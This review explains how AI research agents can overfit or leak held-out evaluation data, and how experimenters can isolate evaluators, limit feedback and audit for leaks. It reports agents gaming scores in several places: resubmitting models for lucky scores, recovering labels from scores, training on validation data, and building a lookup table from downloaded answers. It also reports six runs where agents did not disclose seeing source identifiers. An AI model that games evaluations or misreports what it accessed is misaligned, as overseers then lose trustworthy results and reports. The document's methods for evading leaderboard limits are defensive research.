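| One held-out benchmark per behaviour | The researchers | Testing the top method, then choosing one for further tests |
| Petri, an automated audit | The researchers | Final test |

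The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions, so they could not change one answer at a time. The operating system blocked them from reading the held-out data, which belonged to a separate user account.

For all ten behaviours, the method with the highest search score beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Neither the agents nor the researchers had used held-out scores to select these methods. For the further tests, the researchers chose whichever of the top three methods had the best held-out score. They state that this made the held-out benchmark a validation set, and that Petri was the test. This choice should have little effect, since picking one of three methods reveals at most 1.6 bits of information about the held-out scores.

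In a Petri audit, one language model writes conversations to provoke the unwanted behaviour, and a judge model rates the worst response from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than untrained models for almost every behaviour and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, but this result is slightly less independent than the audit because it came from the same held-out benchmark that had guided the choice of method.

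The audits also suggest that the last part of a search may add little. For hidden instructions, the untrained model scored 8.7, a method from the middle of the ranking 2.5 and the winner 2.1. For deception, the corresponding scores were 7.5, 5.4 and 5.7. Luck may explain some of the winners' lead in the search, since the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is biased upwards, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They do not settle on an explanation because they audited only four methods for each of these two behaviours.

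A method could fail to generalise even when the test questions were hidden. When a team received scores from only one benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. The negative figure means that the method made the model worse. The method had probably adapted to the first benchmark's style, and fresh questions from the same source might not have revealed this. Chen and colleagues therefore required each held-out benchmark to test the same underlying behaviour in a different domain or in new scenarios.

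The separation did not stop agents from trying to exploit noise. A monitoring model flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts as cheating, and 26 of these involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One of these resubmissions reached the top three for its behaviour, but none became a reported method. The monitor relies partly on the agents' written reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, but warns that this might not hold for future models.

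Petri had a different role in a further experiment, where Claude Sonnet 5 used Petri scores to guide its search for ways to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the search used Petri scores, the 65% is a validation result, and the main study's audits cannot serve as an independent test of it.

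In the follow-up, every agent had to describe its method before training, and the system froze the description so that the agent could not revise its reasons after seeing the score. The descriptions did not include a forecast of the score, so they cannot show whether an agent knew which of its methods would succeed. Chen and colleagues' tasks for future research include building a model that predicts, before anyone runs an intervention, whether it will work.

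## Does repeated querying always distort the result?

Repeated querying often distorts the final score only slightly. Researchers have tuned models against the same public test sets for years, and the scores have held up far better than worst-case calculations would suggest. The classifier that reached 63% on random labels had no real pattern to learn, so all of its apparent skill was error. In most research, better candidates exist, and a search can raise its score by finding them.

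### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily reused image-recognition benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models scored 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images, but their ranking barely changed. Each point gained on the old test went with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, so more accurate models tended to lose less. If years of tuning had fitted models to the old images, the newer and more accurate models should have lost the most.

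Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder than the originals. When they built another ImageNet test from the images that human labellers had agreed on most, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test, compared with 11.8 points lower on the first new test. They could not rule out overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, largely avoided the problem of harder images by studying 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part, on which contestants see their scores during the contest, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. The two scores mostly agreed, and any overfitting among the top entries was typically less than one point of accuracy. Most exceptions had very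 small test sets or non-random splits. Whitehill's recovery of 512 labels shows that contestants could have distorted the scores far more, so the scores probably agreed because most contestants were trying to build good models.

### Passing a strategy through 32 tokens

One possible explanation is that successful strategies are short. A researcher may see hundreds of scores but often ends up with a short list of familiar choices, such as model type, learning rate and batch size. Such a list can hold little information about the quirks of particular test items. Bertran, Roth and Wu tested this idea in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* using AI agents, which can start again with no memory of earlier work.

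Copies of Claude Opus played three roles:

1. An explorer edited a training script, trained a model and received its exact score on a validation set. It repeated this for up to several hundred rounds.
2. A compressor read the explorer's records and described the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).
3. A reproducer received only this prompt, the training data and basic starter code, and trained its own model. It could not query the validation set or read the explorer's code.

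None of the three could access a separate held-out set. The eight tasks covered census incomes, synthetic gene data, the sentiment of short texts, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, image generation, language modelling and predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. Most validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 items.

The explorers' validation and held-out scores stayed close on all eight tasks. The explorers set a new best score 41 times, and each time a compressor and a reproducer tried to recreate the result. With either 32 or 64 tokens, the reproducer beat the explorer's validation score or came within 5% of it in 38 of the 41 cases. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10.

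The reproducers' performance depended on the prompts. On six of the tasks, Bertran, Roth and Wu also ran reproducers with an empty prompt, and these did only about as well as the explorer's first model. In language modelling, the explorer's strategy had about 30 non-default choices. Reproducers matched its held-out performance with prompts as short as 16 tokens, but did much worse with eight-token prompts, which no longer specified the batch size and some other settings.

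The 5% tolerance is generous enough that the test would miss mild overfitting. If an explorer scored 94%, a reproducer could score 4.5 points lower and still pass. The limit based on transcript length doesn't help much either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation items, it allows an error of about 20 points for a 32-token prompt. Bertran, Roth and Wu acknowledge that this limit is loose, because it counts every possible string of tokens and the compressor uses only a small fraction of them. It also applies only to the reproducer's model. The held-out scores are therefore better evidence that the explorers did not overfit, and the short prompts help explain why they didn't.

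Neither kind of evidence rules out that Claude had seen some of the validation data in its training. The explorers' gradual improvement counts against this, but Bertran, Roth and Wu say that only newly collected data would settle the question more directly.

### One bit of feedback per model

In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each new model had beaten the best so far. This is a stricter version of Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which also releases a rounded score. Bertran, Roth and Wu ran each task three times with the one-bit answers and three times with exact scores. On held-out data, the explorers with one-bit answers did as well as or slightly better than those with exact scores on all eight tasks, probably because the agents were often choosing between quite different strategies and only needed to know which was better.

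One-bit answers also allow a statistical guarantee on the error. Bertran, Roth and Wu fixed a budget of 50 queries and at most seven improvements before each run. With 5,000 validation items, the limit on the error rises from 2.4 points for the first improvement to 4.7 points for the seventh, and all seven limits hold together with 95% confidence. An experimenter who chose the budget after seeing the run could not use these limits.

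For classification tasks, a sharper inequality than Hoeffding's gives smaller margins. The table shows the final model in each of the five classification tasks.

| Task | Validation items | Final accuracy | Margin from Hoeffding's inequality | Sharper margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic gene data | 20,000 | 74.9% | 2.35 points | 2.07 points |
| Census incomes | 50,000 | 81.9% | 1.49 points | 1.16 points |
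| Sentiment | 20,000 | 94.3% | 1.97 points | 0.96 points |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 66.0% | 2.10 points | 2.01 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | 4.70 points | 2.50 points |

Validation and held-out accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, always within the limits. The experimenter can also use the margins to confirm progress without a fresh test set. If the intervals around an early model's accuracy and a later model's do not overlap, the later model is better on new data from the same source.

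### Agents told to maximise the score at all costs

The same agents did overfit when Bertran, Roth and Wu encouraged them to. In the main experiment, the agents had been told to try a range of approaches and use the metric to choose among them. In this one, the explorers could open the validation data, including the labels, and were told to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". The researchers also changed some tasks to reward memorisation. For CIFAR-10, for example, they cut the validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and deliberately mislabelled 10% of them.

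The explorers trained on the validation data, either by mixing it into the training set or by fine-tuning a finished model on it. They set a new best score 102 times, and in 38 of these cases the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result.

If a high score comes from training on the validation data, a reproducer without that data should fail to match the score. Bertran, Roth and Wu gave reproducers prompts of up to 128 tokens and counted a reproduction as failed when the explorer's validation result was more than 5% better than the reproducer's.

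| | Reproducer failed | Reproducer succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Validation more than 10% better than held-out | 38 | 0 |
| Smaller gap, or none | 6 | 58 |

The test detected all 38 cases of overfitting, a sensitivity of 100%. It correctly passed 58 of the other 64, a specificity of 91%. Some of the six false alarms may have been milder overfitting, since a validation result 8% better than the held-out result counts as a smaller gap in this table.

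These figures come from an easy case for the test, because the overfitting was severe and every exploit required the validation data during training. The test could miss subtler exploits. For example, recovering five labels by changing one prediction at a time would raise accuracy on 5,000 items by at most 0.1 percentage points, far below the 5% threshold. The experiment also changed the instructions, the access and sometimes the data at once, so it does not show how much the aggressive instructions contributed.

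Agents can exploit a validation set without opening it. Anthropic's automated researchers did this by recovering labels from scores. The explorers in the main experiment also received exact scores, but their validation and held-out results stayed close to each other. The two studies differed in tasks, instructions and running time, and nobody has tested which of these explains the different outcomes.

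### Noise that looked like overfitting

Earlier studies of research agents found that performance on the final test peaked and then declined as a search went on, and attributed the decline to overfitting to the validation data. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) check this explanation using a system from Meta whose agents compete in 30 past Kaggle contests. The main measure is percentile rank, which places the agent's entry among the human entries on a scale from 0 to 100.

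In the earlier systems, agents divided the data themselves and reported their own scores. A candidate could therefore win because of an easy split or a bug in its scoring code. AIRA2 divides the labelled data once, before the search starts:

- 80% is for training, and the agents can see it.
- 10% is for scoring candidates during the search. The agents receive the scores but not the labels.
- 10% is for choosing the final candidate after the search. The agents receive nothing from it.

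A separate process scores every candidate on the same items. With this arrangement, the average percentile rank was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72, compared with 56.8 and 56.3 when agents scored themselves. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute 13.0 points of the difference at 24 hours and 18.4 points at 72 hours to the arrangement.

The agents were now querying one fixed set for three days, and the theory of adaptive analysis predicts a risk of overfitting under those conditions. Overfitting to that set should have made candidates chosen by search score do progressively worse on the final test. But results kept improving, and choosing with the unseen 10% made only a marginal difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation rather than memorised data. They warn that true overfitting could still appear as agents get more computing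 time.

The chosen candidates still scored about four points lower on the final test than the best available candidates. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because the highest of many test scores is partly luck. The comparison with self-scoring doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reducing noise, because the new arrangement also stopped agents from gaming their own scores.

Controlling the scores did not prevent every other kind of leakage. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on 20 research tasks from a benchmark called AIRS-Bench, where it beat the best recorded result on 11. They read the code and found integrity problems in five of the 11. In a task about financial questions, the agent had downloaded the published answers and built a lookup table from them. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a previous best of 0.78. The download made this result meaningless, although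 three days of scores had done little damage in the Kaggle contests.

### The gap across six research agents

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between validation and test results for six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. Each agent had 100 steps to improve an existing method and saw only validation results. The version with the best validation result was then tested once on data the agent had never queried. Every agent used GPT-5.4 and attempted each task three times, for 324 runs in all.

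Zou and colleagues put the tasks on a common scale by dividing each improvement by the difference between the best and worst possible scores. The gap is the absolute difference between the validation and test improvements.

| Agent | Average test improvement | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Autoresearch | 0.192 | 0.033 |
| AIDE | 0.178 | 0.027 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.151 | 0.045 |
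| The AI Scientist v1 | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| AIRA | 0.132 | 0.040 |

The average gap between validation and test results was about an eighth of the average improvement for the AI Scientist v2, and about 30% for OpenEvolve and AIRA. The gap measures overfitting only indirectly, because it includes sampling error and also counts runs that did better on the test than in validation. Runs with larger improvements did not have significantly larger gaps (rank correlation 0.097, p = 0.08), so there is no clear sign that the most successful runs owed their results to overfitting. But the differences between agents are sometimes smaller than the gaps, so validation results alone would be a poor basis for ranking the agents.

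### Small validation sets

The reassuring results come mostly from validation sets with thousands of items. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents improve the software around another agent, using 36 development tasks and 53 test tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Code raised the development score by 16.67 points (six tasks) but the test score by only 1.89 points (one task). On a set of web-browsing questions, the gain was 2.5 points in development and 8 on the test. The development gain overstated the test gain in the first case and understated it in the second, which suggests that small samples were at least part of the problem.

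Jin and colleagues' system, Arbor, scored highest on the Terminal-Bench test, with 77.36% against 71.70% for Claude Code, a lead of three tasks out of 53. However, Arbor accepts a change only if it improves the test score, so part of that lead may come from selecting changes on the test set.

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote programs to process recordings of Quran recitation. The agents knew that a held-out set existed and that memorised answers would not carry over to it. One run with OpenAI's Codex reduced the error to 0.0075 on the data that guided the search, while a run with Claude reached 0.0441. On the held-out recordings, the Codex run did slightly worse than the Claude run, with an error of 0.0869 compared with 0.0796.

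A search guided by a small validation set can still improve results on new tasks. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports a search for better instructions using only 24 validation tasks. On 500 tasks about other topics, the average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain was smaller than in validation, which the paper attributes to choosing between prompts with a small sample and a noisy judge. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) finds a similar pattern when programs tune a model's settings. The harm was usually mild, but in about 10% of cases the chosen settings did worse on new data than the default or the first ones tried.

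### An accurate score is not a forecast

These studies all concern whether a score describes how the final model will perform on new data. An accurate score supports a search claim but not a prediction claim, as with the unskilled generator that could run the postage test fifty times.

The agents in these experiments appear to have relied heavily on the results of their queries. In Zou and colleagues' study, the best validation result came on average between the 49th and the 91st of the 100 steps, depending on the agent. On the synthetic gene data in *What Fits*, reproducers with an empty prompt averaged 61.8%, while an explorer that received one-bit answers reached about 75%. These figures show how much the agents gained after the queries began, but they do not measure foresight, because neither study asked an agent to forecast its results.

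The reproducers trained good models without making a single query, but this doesn't show that they predicted what would work, because their prompts summarised what an explorer had learned from its queries. Thirty-two tokens are too few to describe the quirks of thousands of validation items, but they are enough to name the winning strategy. A leak of that size can leave the final score accurate while making it impossible to credit the generator with predicting the result.

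## How should queries be restricted while candidates are generated?

To support a prediction claim, the experimenter must withhold all outcomes until the generator has fixed its candidates and predictions. To support a search claim, the experimenter can instead limit what the generator learns from each outcome. Both require an isolated evaluator, because restricting access to scores does little if the generator can also read results from a log file.

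### Fixing predictions before any outcome

For the pool of postage programs, the procedure could be:

1. The generator writes a file that lists its nominations and the probability that each will pass.
2. The experimenter publishes a hash of the file, with the date.
3. The experimenter runs the hidden test once on the nominated programs.
4. The experimenter publishes the file and the results, and anyone can recalculate the hash.

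A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A match therefore shows that these exact predictions existed when the hash was published. The file should also contain a long random string. Ten pass-or-fail predictions have only 1,024 possible forms, so without the random string anyone could hash them all and discover the predictions before the test.

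A hash does not show how the generator made its predictions, since a generator that had already seen the results could also publish one. An experimenter could also publish 1,024 hashes, one for each possible set of ten yes-or-no predictions, and later reveal only the file with the correct predictions. Readers need to know how many hashes the experimenter published and what the generator could access before making its predictions.

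*GlucoAgent* (2026) reports a procedure of this kind for an agent that forecasts blood glucose. The researchers recorded a hash of the system's configuration before scoring any held-out case and did not change the configuration afterwards. The agent's sandbox had no correct values, scoring code or network access. The agent saved its forecasts, and a program outside the sandbox then scored them. Saving the forecasts matters because a language model's answers can vary even when the configuration is fixed, so someone could rerun the agent until it did well.

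The experimenter should also check the test's contents before sealing it. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), the researchers fixed the test data before the agents began work, and fixed the final training procedure before using that data. Even so, 26.7% of the galaxies in one test set also appeared in the training or validation data of the research phase, because the source datasets overlapped. Excluding those galaxies did not meaningfully change the results, but the researchers could not have known that in advance.

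*Science Prediction Universe* (2026) tests prediction by asking agents to rank scientific experiments by their measured results. The grader runs in a container (an isolated environment with its own files) that the agent cannot reach, and it reads only the submitted ranking. To avoid giving hints, the task hides the study's name, describes every experiment with the same template and shuffles the order. As a check, the researchers submitted the experiments in the order shown, which scored an average of 0.030 over 100 tasks, lower than every agent they tested.

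The agents could search for background information through monitored tools, so they might have come across the published results. They were required to stop and report it if they did. In 46 runs the agent saw a DOI, a publication's permanent identifier, and in 40 of these it disclosed this in its report. In the other six it did not, so an experimenter needs a log of what the agent saw as well as the agent's own account. Runs in which agents saw identifiers of the source study did not score significantly higher than the rest.

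### Predictions made during a search

AgentDiscover requires two predictions before each submission, one in words and one of the score. Farahbakhsh and colleagues store both with the program before scoring it, and the reply to each submission also lists the session's earlier scores with their predictions.

Only predictions made before any feedback are blind. Later ones may be easy because the agent knows the previous scores. If the last four scores were 0.70, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.72, a program that always repeated the previous score would have been wrong by less than 0.01 on average, without reading any candidates. An experimenter should compare the agent's later predictions with this simple forecast and credit the agent only with the improvement over it.

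Starting a new session does not make the predictions blind again, because the new agent receives the earlier scores. An experimenter could get more blind predictions by asking for twenty candidates, each with a prediction, before scoring any of them. This is an inefficient way to search, because the generator cannot use the first result to improve the second candidate. One experiment can still test both claims if the blind round comes before the search with feedback.

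### Isolating the evaluator

Farahbakhsh and colleagues tightened AgentDiscover's safeguards after finding the two leaks in the load-balancing task. The tightened safeguards are a useful model for other experiments, although each has gaps.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues kept the evaluator out of the agent's container. They gave each agent a new Git repository, so the version history could not contain the evaluator's code. They downloaded the hidden data before any candidate existed and stored it where no agent could see it. The container still needed a network connection to reach the language model, so they removed the agent's web tools by default and told it not to look up results in any other way. That instruction works only if the agent obeys it, and isolation cannot remove answers that the model learned in training.

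The server copies each program the agent submits and runs the copy in a separate container without network access, so the program cannot download answers or send hidden data elsewhere. Two of the container settings that AgentDiscover supports cannot switch off the network, but the published experiments used neither.

The submitted program receives only the public inputs, with an empty directory in place of the private data. It passes its solution to a separate process that calculates the score. The scorer accepts only the expected types of data, because opening some Python files can run code hidden in them. This protects the calculation, but the scorer must still check that the solution is complete and follows the task's rules. The separation does not prevent leakage if the public inputs reveal outcomes, as the workloads did in the load-balancing task.

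Finally, the server withholds whatever the program prints, along with any error messages. The drawback is that the agent cannot see why a program crashed in the evaluator and must try to reproduce the fault with public data. The agent still gets some information from the database, which shows each program's score, whether the evaluation succeeded, and any other measurements the evaluator reports. A program could be written to crash on a certain input, which would send the agent one bit per run. The experimenter should either remove the fields other than the score or count them as part of the transcript.

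### The Ladder

If the score is the only remaining route, the experimenter can limit how much it reveals. Blum and Hardt's Ladder does this by releasing a new score only for a clear improvement:

1. Choose a step size, such as 0.01.
2. Score each candidate on the hidden data.
3. If the score beats the last released score by more than the step, round it to the nearest step and release it.
4. Otherwise, release the previous score again.

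The table shows a short run with a step of 0.01.

| Candidate | Actual score | Score needed | Released score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.703 | none | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.708 | above 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.714 | above 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.690 | above 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.719 | above 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.732 | above 0.72 | 0.73 |

The generator receives the same answer for candidates 4 and 5, although one was much worse than the best so far and the other was slightly better. This is the method's main drawback, since information about which failures came close often helps a search.

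The method works because, with a step of 0.01, the released score can rise only about 100 times, however many candidates the generator submits. Every other answer repeats the previous one, so far fewer sequences of answers are possible. Blum and Hardt prove that with k submissions and n test items, the error is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). If the evaluator returns every score, the error can grow with √(k/n). The guarantee covers only the best score so far, not each candidate's score.

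The guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. With 10,000 items, 1,000 submissions and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, Blum and Hardt's formula allows an error of about 16 points, even at the best step size. This is still better than the bound for releasing 1,000 exact scores, which is based on transcript length and allows an error of 68 points, too large to be useful.

The Ladder did better in practice than this limit suggests. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step size against the majority-vote method on 4,000 random labels. The released score rose no further than the best of that many random guesses would be expected to reach. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The ranking hardly changed, which suggests honest contestants would lose little under the Ladder. Contestants had not overfitted much in that contest, so the replay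 is weaker evidence that the Ladder prevents overfitting.

### Ways around the Ladder

The Ladder's guarantee assumes that each contestant has one account. Zheng (2015) shows in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* that with M accounts, the limit on the error grows with the cube root of M. A contestant who opened a new account for every submission would receive every score, because an account's first submission always counts as an improvement. AI agents that share their findings are equivalent to one contestant with several accounts. Giving each of nine agents its own Ladder would roughly double the limit, so the team should share one.

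Rankings can reveal as much as scores. In another of Zheng's examples, a contestant with two accounts sees only exact ranks. The contestant submits a list of predictions from one account, changes one prediction, and submits the new list from the other. The ranks show which list was better. By repeating this, the contestant can eventually reach a perfect score without seeing any scores. An experimenter therefore answers a query by telling an agent that its candidate is in third place.

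The version that sets its own step has a further weakness. It releases a score if the improvement is large compared with the variation in the item-by-item differences between the new candidate and the best one, so the required improvement is tiny when the two are nearly identical. Zheng exploits this by changing two predictions at a time. On a test with n items, the score rises by 2/n if both changes are right, which exceeds the required improvement of about 1.4/n.

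Small test sets are vulnerable even with a single account. Chaibub Neto and colleagues simulated a task with 1,000 features, none related to the value to be predicted, and a leaderboard set of only about 40 cases. Their method submits a model for each feature in turn and keeps the last feature that improved the released score. It then tries that feature together with each of the others, and so on.

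After ten rounds, or nearly 10,000 submissions, the model's error on the Ladder's leaderboard was about 0.4. Its expected error on new data was about 1, no better than always predicting the average. The Ladder reduced the number of informative answers, but each new best score still showed which feature happened to fit those 40 cases. Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose releasing the average score over random resamples of the test cases instead of the actual score. The added noise makes it harder to pick out features that fit by luck, and in their experiments this version compared favourably with the original.

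Zheng estimates that the Ladder needs about a thousand test items for an error of 0.1 and a million for an error of 0.01, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. Zheng's full formula gives about 22 million items for an error of 0.01 with one account, 1,000 submissions and a 5% risk. The formula describes the worst case, so a smaller test may be accurate enough, but the formula does not guarantee it.

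### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout for an analyst who has full access to a training set but can query the held-out set only through an algorithm. It reveals a held-out score only when the training score looks misleading:

1. Choose a threshold, such as 0.04, and a budget for the number of held-out scores to reveal.
2. Calculate each candidate's score on the training set and on the held-out set.
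3. If the two differ by less than the threshold plus some random noise, return the training score.
4. Otherwise, return the held-out score plus random noise and reduce the budget by one.
5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

Here is an invented run with a budget of three.

| Training score | Held-out score | Threshold with noise | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.043 | 0.70 | 3 |
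| 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.036 | 0.78 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.047 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.038 | 0.76 | 1 |

The first two answers show only that the training and held-out scores are close. The third shows that the candidate has overfitted the training set. The noise prevents the generator from learning much about any single held-out item.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, with a large enough held-out set, all the answers are probably accurate until the budget runs out. A generator can make a very large number of queries if few candidates overfit, but it will use up the budget quickly if it repeatedly memorises the training set.

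For 1,000 queries, a budget of ten, an error of 10 points and a 5% risk, the theorem requires about 17 million held-out items. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof are not intended for direct use, and they used weaker settings in their experiments. The theorem's guarantee does not cover those experiments, but the results are encouraging. With 10,000 held-out examples and a threshold of 0.04, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting that had produced an accuracy of 63% on random labels. Its answers could still be wrong by up to 4 points, because it returns the training score whenever that score is within about 4 points of the held-out score. In a second simulation, 20 of the 10,000 attributes had a weak real connection to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

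### Stopping at the first pass

Some searches need only one candidate that meets a fixed standard. For these, *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes that the evaluator return only "pass" or "fail" and stop answering queries after one or a few candidates have passed.

If the search stops at the first pass, every earlier answer must have been "fail". The generator therefore tries the same candidates it would have written if it had known in advance that every answer would be "fail", so the bound for a fixed list applies even though the generator waits for each answer before writing the next candidate. With a 1,000-item test, a standard of 80% accuracy and a limit of 10,000 candidates, the margin is 8.0 points, so with 95% confidence a candidate that passes has a true accuracy of at least 72%.

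The experimenter must set the standard for passing before the search begins. The generator needs other data to guide its work because a string of failures provides very little information. If the search continues after a pass, the number of possible transcripts starts to grow.

This method gives good evidence about the accepted candidate but no evidence that the generator can predict the evaluator, since a generator with no skill could also find a passing candidate by trying enough of them.

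### Comparing limits on queries

The table applies the limit based on transcript length to a test with 10,000 items and a 5% risk of error.

| What the generator receives | Limit on the error | What the search loses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 exact scores | 15.2 points | Nothing |
| 50 scores rounded to whole percentage points | 10.8 points | Sight of small gains |
| 10 exact scores | 6.9 points | Four-fifths of its queries |
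| 50 answers on whether a candidate beat the best so far, with at most seven improvements | 3.3 points | The size of each gain |
| Up to 50 pass-or-fail answers, stopping at the first pass | 1.9 points | Almost all guidance |
| Nothing from this test set | 1.4 points | All feedback from this set |

A cap on queries limits the number of scores returned but not how much each one reveals. In Anthropic's experiment, only a cap of about ten submissions suppressed the agents' exploits. Rounding scores reduces what each one reveals, but rounding to whole points still leaves almost seven bits of information per score. Chaibub Neto and colleagues point out that both measures make it harder for honest participants to improve their models.

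One-bit answers are a better option than rounding because they reduce the limit far more, and in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* agents that received them did as well as agents with exact scores. They would be less suitable for a search that depends on accumulating tiny gains, since the best candidate may have won by luck and the agent cannot tell how small the margin was.

Separate datasets allow the generator to have detailed feedback without spoiling the final estimate. *Strategist* (2026), which describes an agent that improves reasoning strategies, uses four:

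- The agent sees everything in the training set, including a record of the reasoning on each question.
- It receives only overall scores from the validation set.
- It receives nothing from a hidden set, which the researchers use together with the validation set to choose the final strategy.
- The researchers use the test set only for the final result.

The agent also keeps notes for later tasks, and these draw only on the training set. Otherwise, a note could carry information about the hidden set into the next search.

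The drawback is that each set is smaller. Most benchmarks in *Strategist* have 100 questions in each of the first three sets and about 200 in the test set. For a single candidate fixed in advance, 200 questions give a margin of 9.6 points, so a small gain on the test would be weak evidence. Hambardzumyan and colleagues set aside 20% of their training data for search and selection. With limited data, an experimenter may do better to combine the search and selection sets and return one-bit answers, while keeping the final test separate.

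### What each measure leaves open

| Measure | Route closed | Route left open |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a hash of the predictions | Changing predictions after the results arrive | Results seen earlier, or several hashes with only one revealed |
| Open a sealed test once | Choosing candidates by their test scores | Test items that also appear in the training data |
| Record a prediction before each submission | Rewriting a prediction after its own outcome | Learning from earlier outcomes |
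| Keep the evaluator outside the agent's container | Reading hidden files or scoring code | The submitted program, the internet and the model's training data |
| Run candidates without private data or a network | Programs that read or download answers | Inputs that reveal earlier outcomes |
| Pass only the solution to the scorer | Changing the score directly | Invalid solutions that the scorer fails to reject |
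| Withhold printed output and error messages | Copying hidden data into the feedback | Scores, crashes and extra measurements |
| Cap the number of queries | Recovering labels through a long series of queries | A few well-chosen queries, or extra accounts |
| Round the scores | Reading several labels from one detailed score | Majority votes over many submissions |
| Use the Ladder | Learning from small changes in the score | Several accounts, exact ranks and stepwise selection on small tests |
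| Use Thresholdout | Learning held-out scores when they match the training scores | A limited number of noisy held-out scores |
| Return one bit per query | Learning the size of a gain or loss | Slow overfitting over many queries |
| Separate the search, selection and test sets | Search scores inflating the final estimate | People who see the test result and start again |

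## How can an experimenter find out whether the evaluator leaked?

Safeguards can fail without anyone noticing, so an experimenter should check after a run whether outcomes reached the generator. The easiest step is to list the evaluator state and work out from the logs what the generator could have read. The experimenter can then use planted secrets and random outcomes to test directly for routes through which outcomes could have leaked, and use new data to check whether the result holds without those routes.

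### Listing the evaluator state

The list should include files that no longer look like results. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (Meiklejohn, 2026) counts any file made from test data as test data. Meiklejohn had set an autonomous research program to build a system that recognises songs in live recordings, and the program generated many such files. A threshold depends on outcomes if the program chose it by comparing results on test recordings. The order of a list ranked by test performance also depends on outcomes, even if the list contains no scores.

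For the pool of postage programs, the list might begin like this:

| Item | How it depends on outcomes | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Results file | It lists the programs that passed | The evaluator's folder and its backups |
| Correct prices | They determine every outcome | Test code and test data |
| Error logs | They name parcels that a program got wrong | Temporary folders and shared storage |
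| Order of the pool | Someone sorted the programs by score | The file that the generator receives |
| Acceptance threshold | The experimenter set it after seeing which programs failed | Settings files |
| The generator's notes | They summarise earlier results | Databases and memory folders |
| The prompt | The experimenter rewrote it after a poor run | Earlier versions of the prompt |

For each item, the experimenter should note when it came into existence, which files it came from and which accounts could read it.

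### What the generator could read, and when

For each candidate, the experimenter then finds when the generator committed to it and marks every outcome the generator could already read. Suppose the generator saved its nominations at 14:00. The results file dates from the day before, but only the evaluator's account could open it. A log from 13:20 names three failed programs and was in a folder the generator could open. More scores arrived at 15:30. Only the 13:20 log was both early enough and readable, so the experimenter should check whether the generator opened it and whether it had nominated any of the three programs before that.

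This reconstruction depends on logging set up before the run. *LeakBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build clinical models, stores each prompt, all tool output and the agent's unedited final response. It also records every call to the model, including failed ones, with request and reply times. An index of file hashes reveals later changes to the records. Before the first call, a dry run prints the messages and the local data that the agent's code will be able to read, so the experimenter can spot an exposed file.

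AgentDiscover's database stores the agent's account of what it used separately from the logged one. With each candidate, the agent declares which earlier candidates and files it used. The surrounding software reconstructs from the session log which ones the agent fetched, and the agent cannot edit that record. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call the declarations "claims" and the logged entries "facts".

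If the log contains a file that the agent did not declare, the agent may have used an outcome without disclosing it. A declared source with no log entry also needs an explanation, since the information may have arrived by a route that the log doesn't cover. The database links these entries to a whole session, so an auditor needs the times of individual calls to tell whether the agent read a score before or after writing a particular candidate. A session log also covers only the agent, so it would not have recorded the load-balancing programs opening the hidden workload later, while the evaluator was running them.

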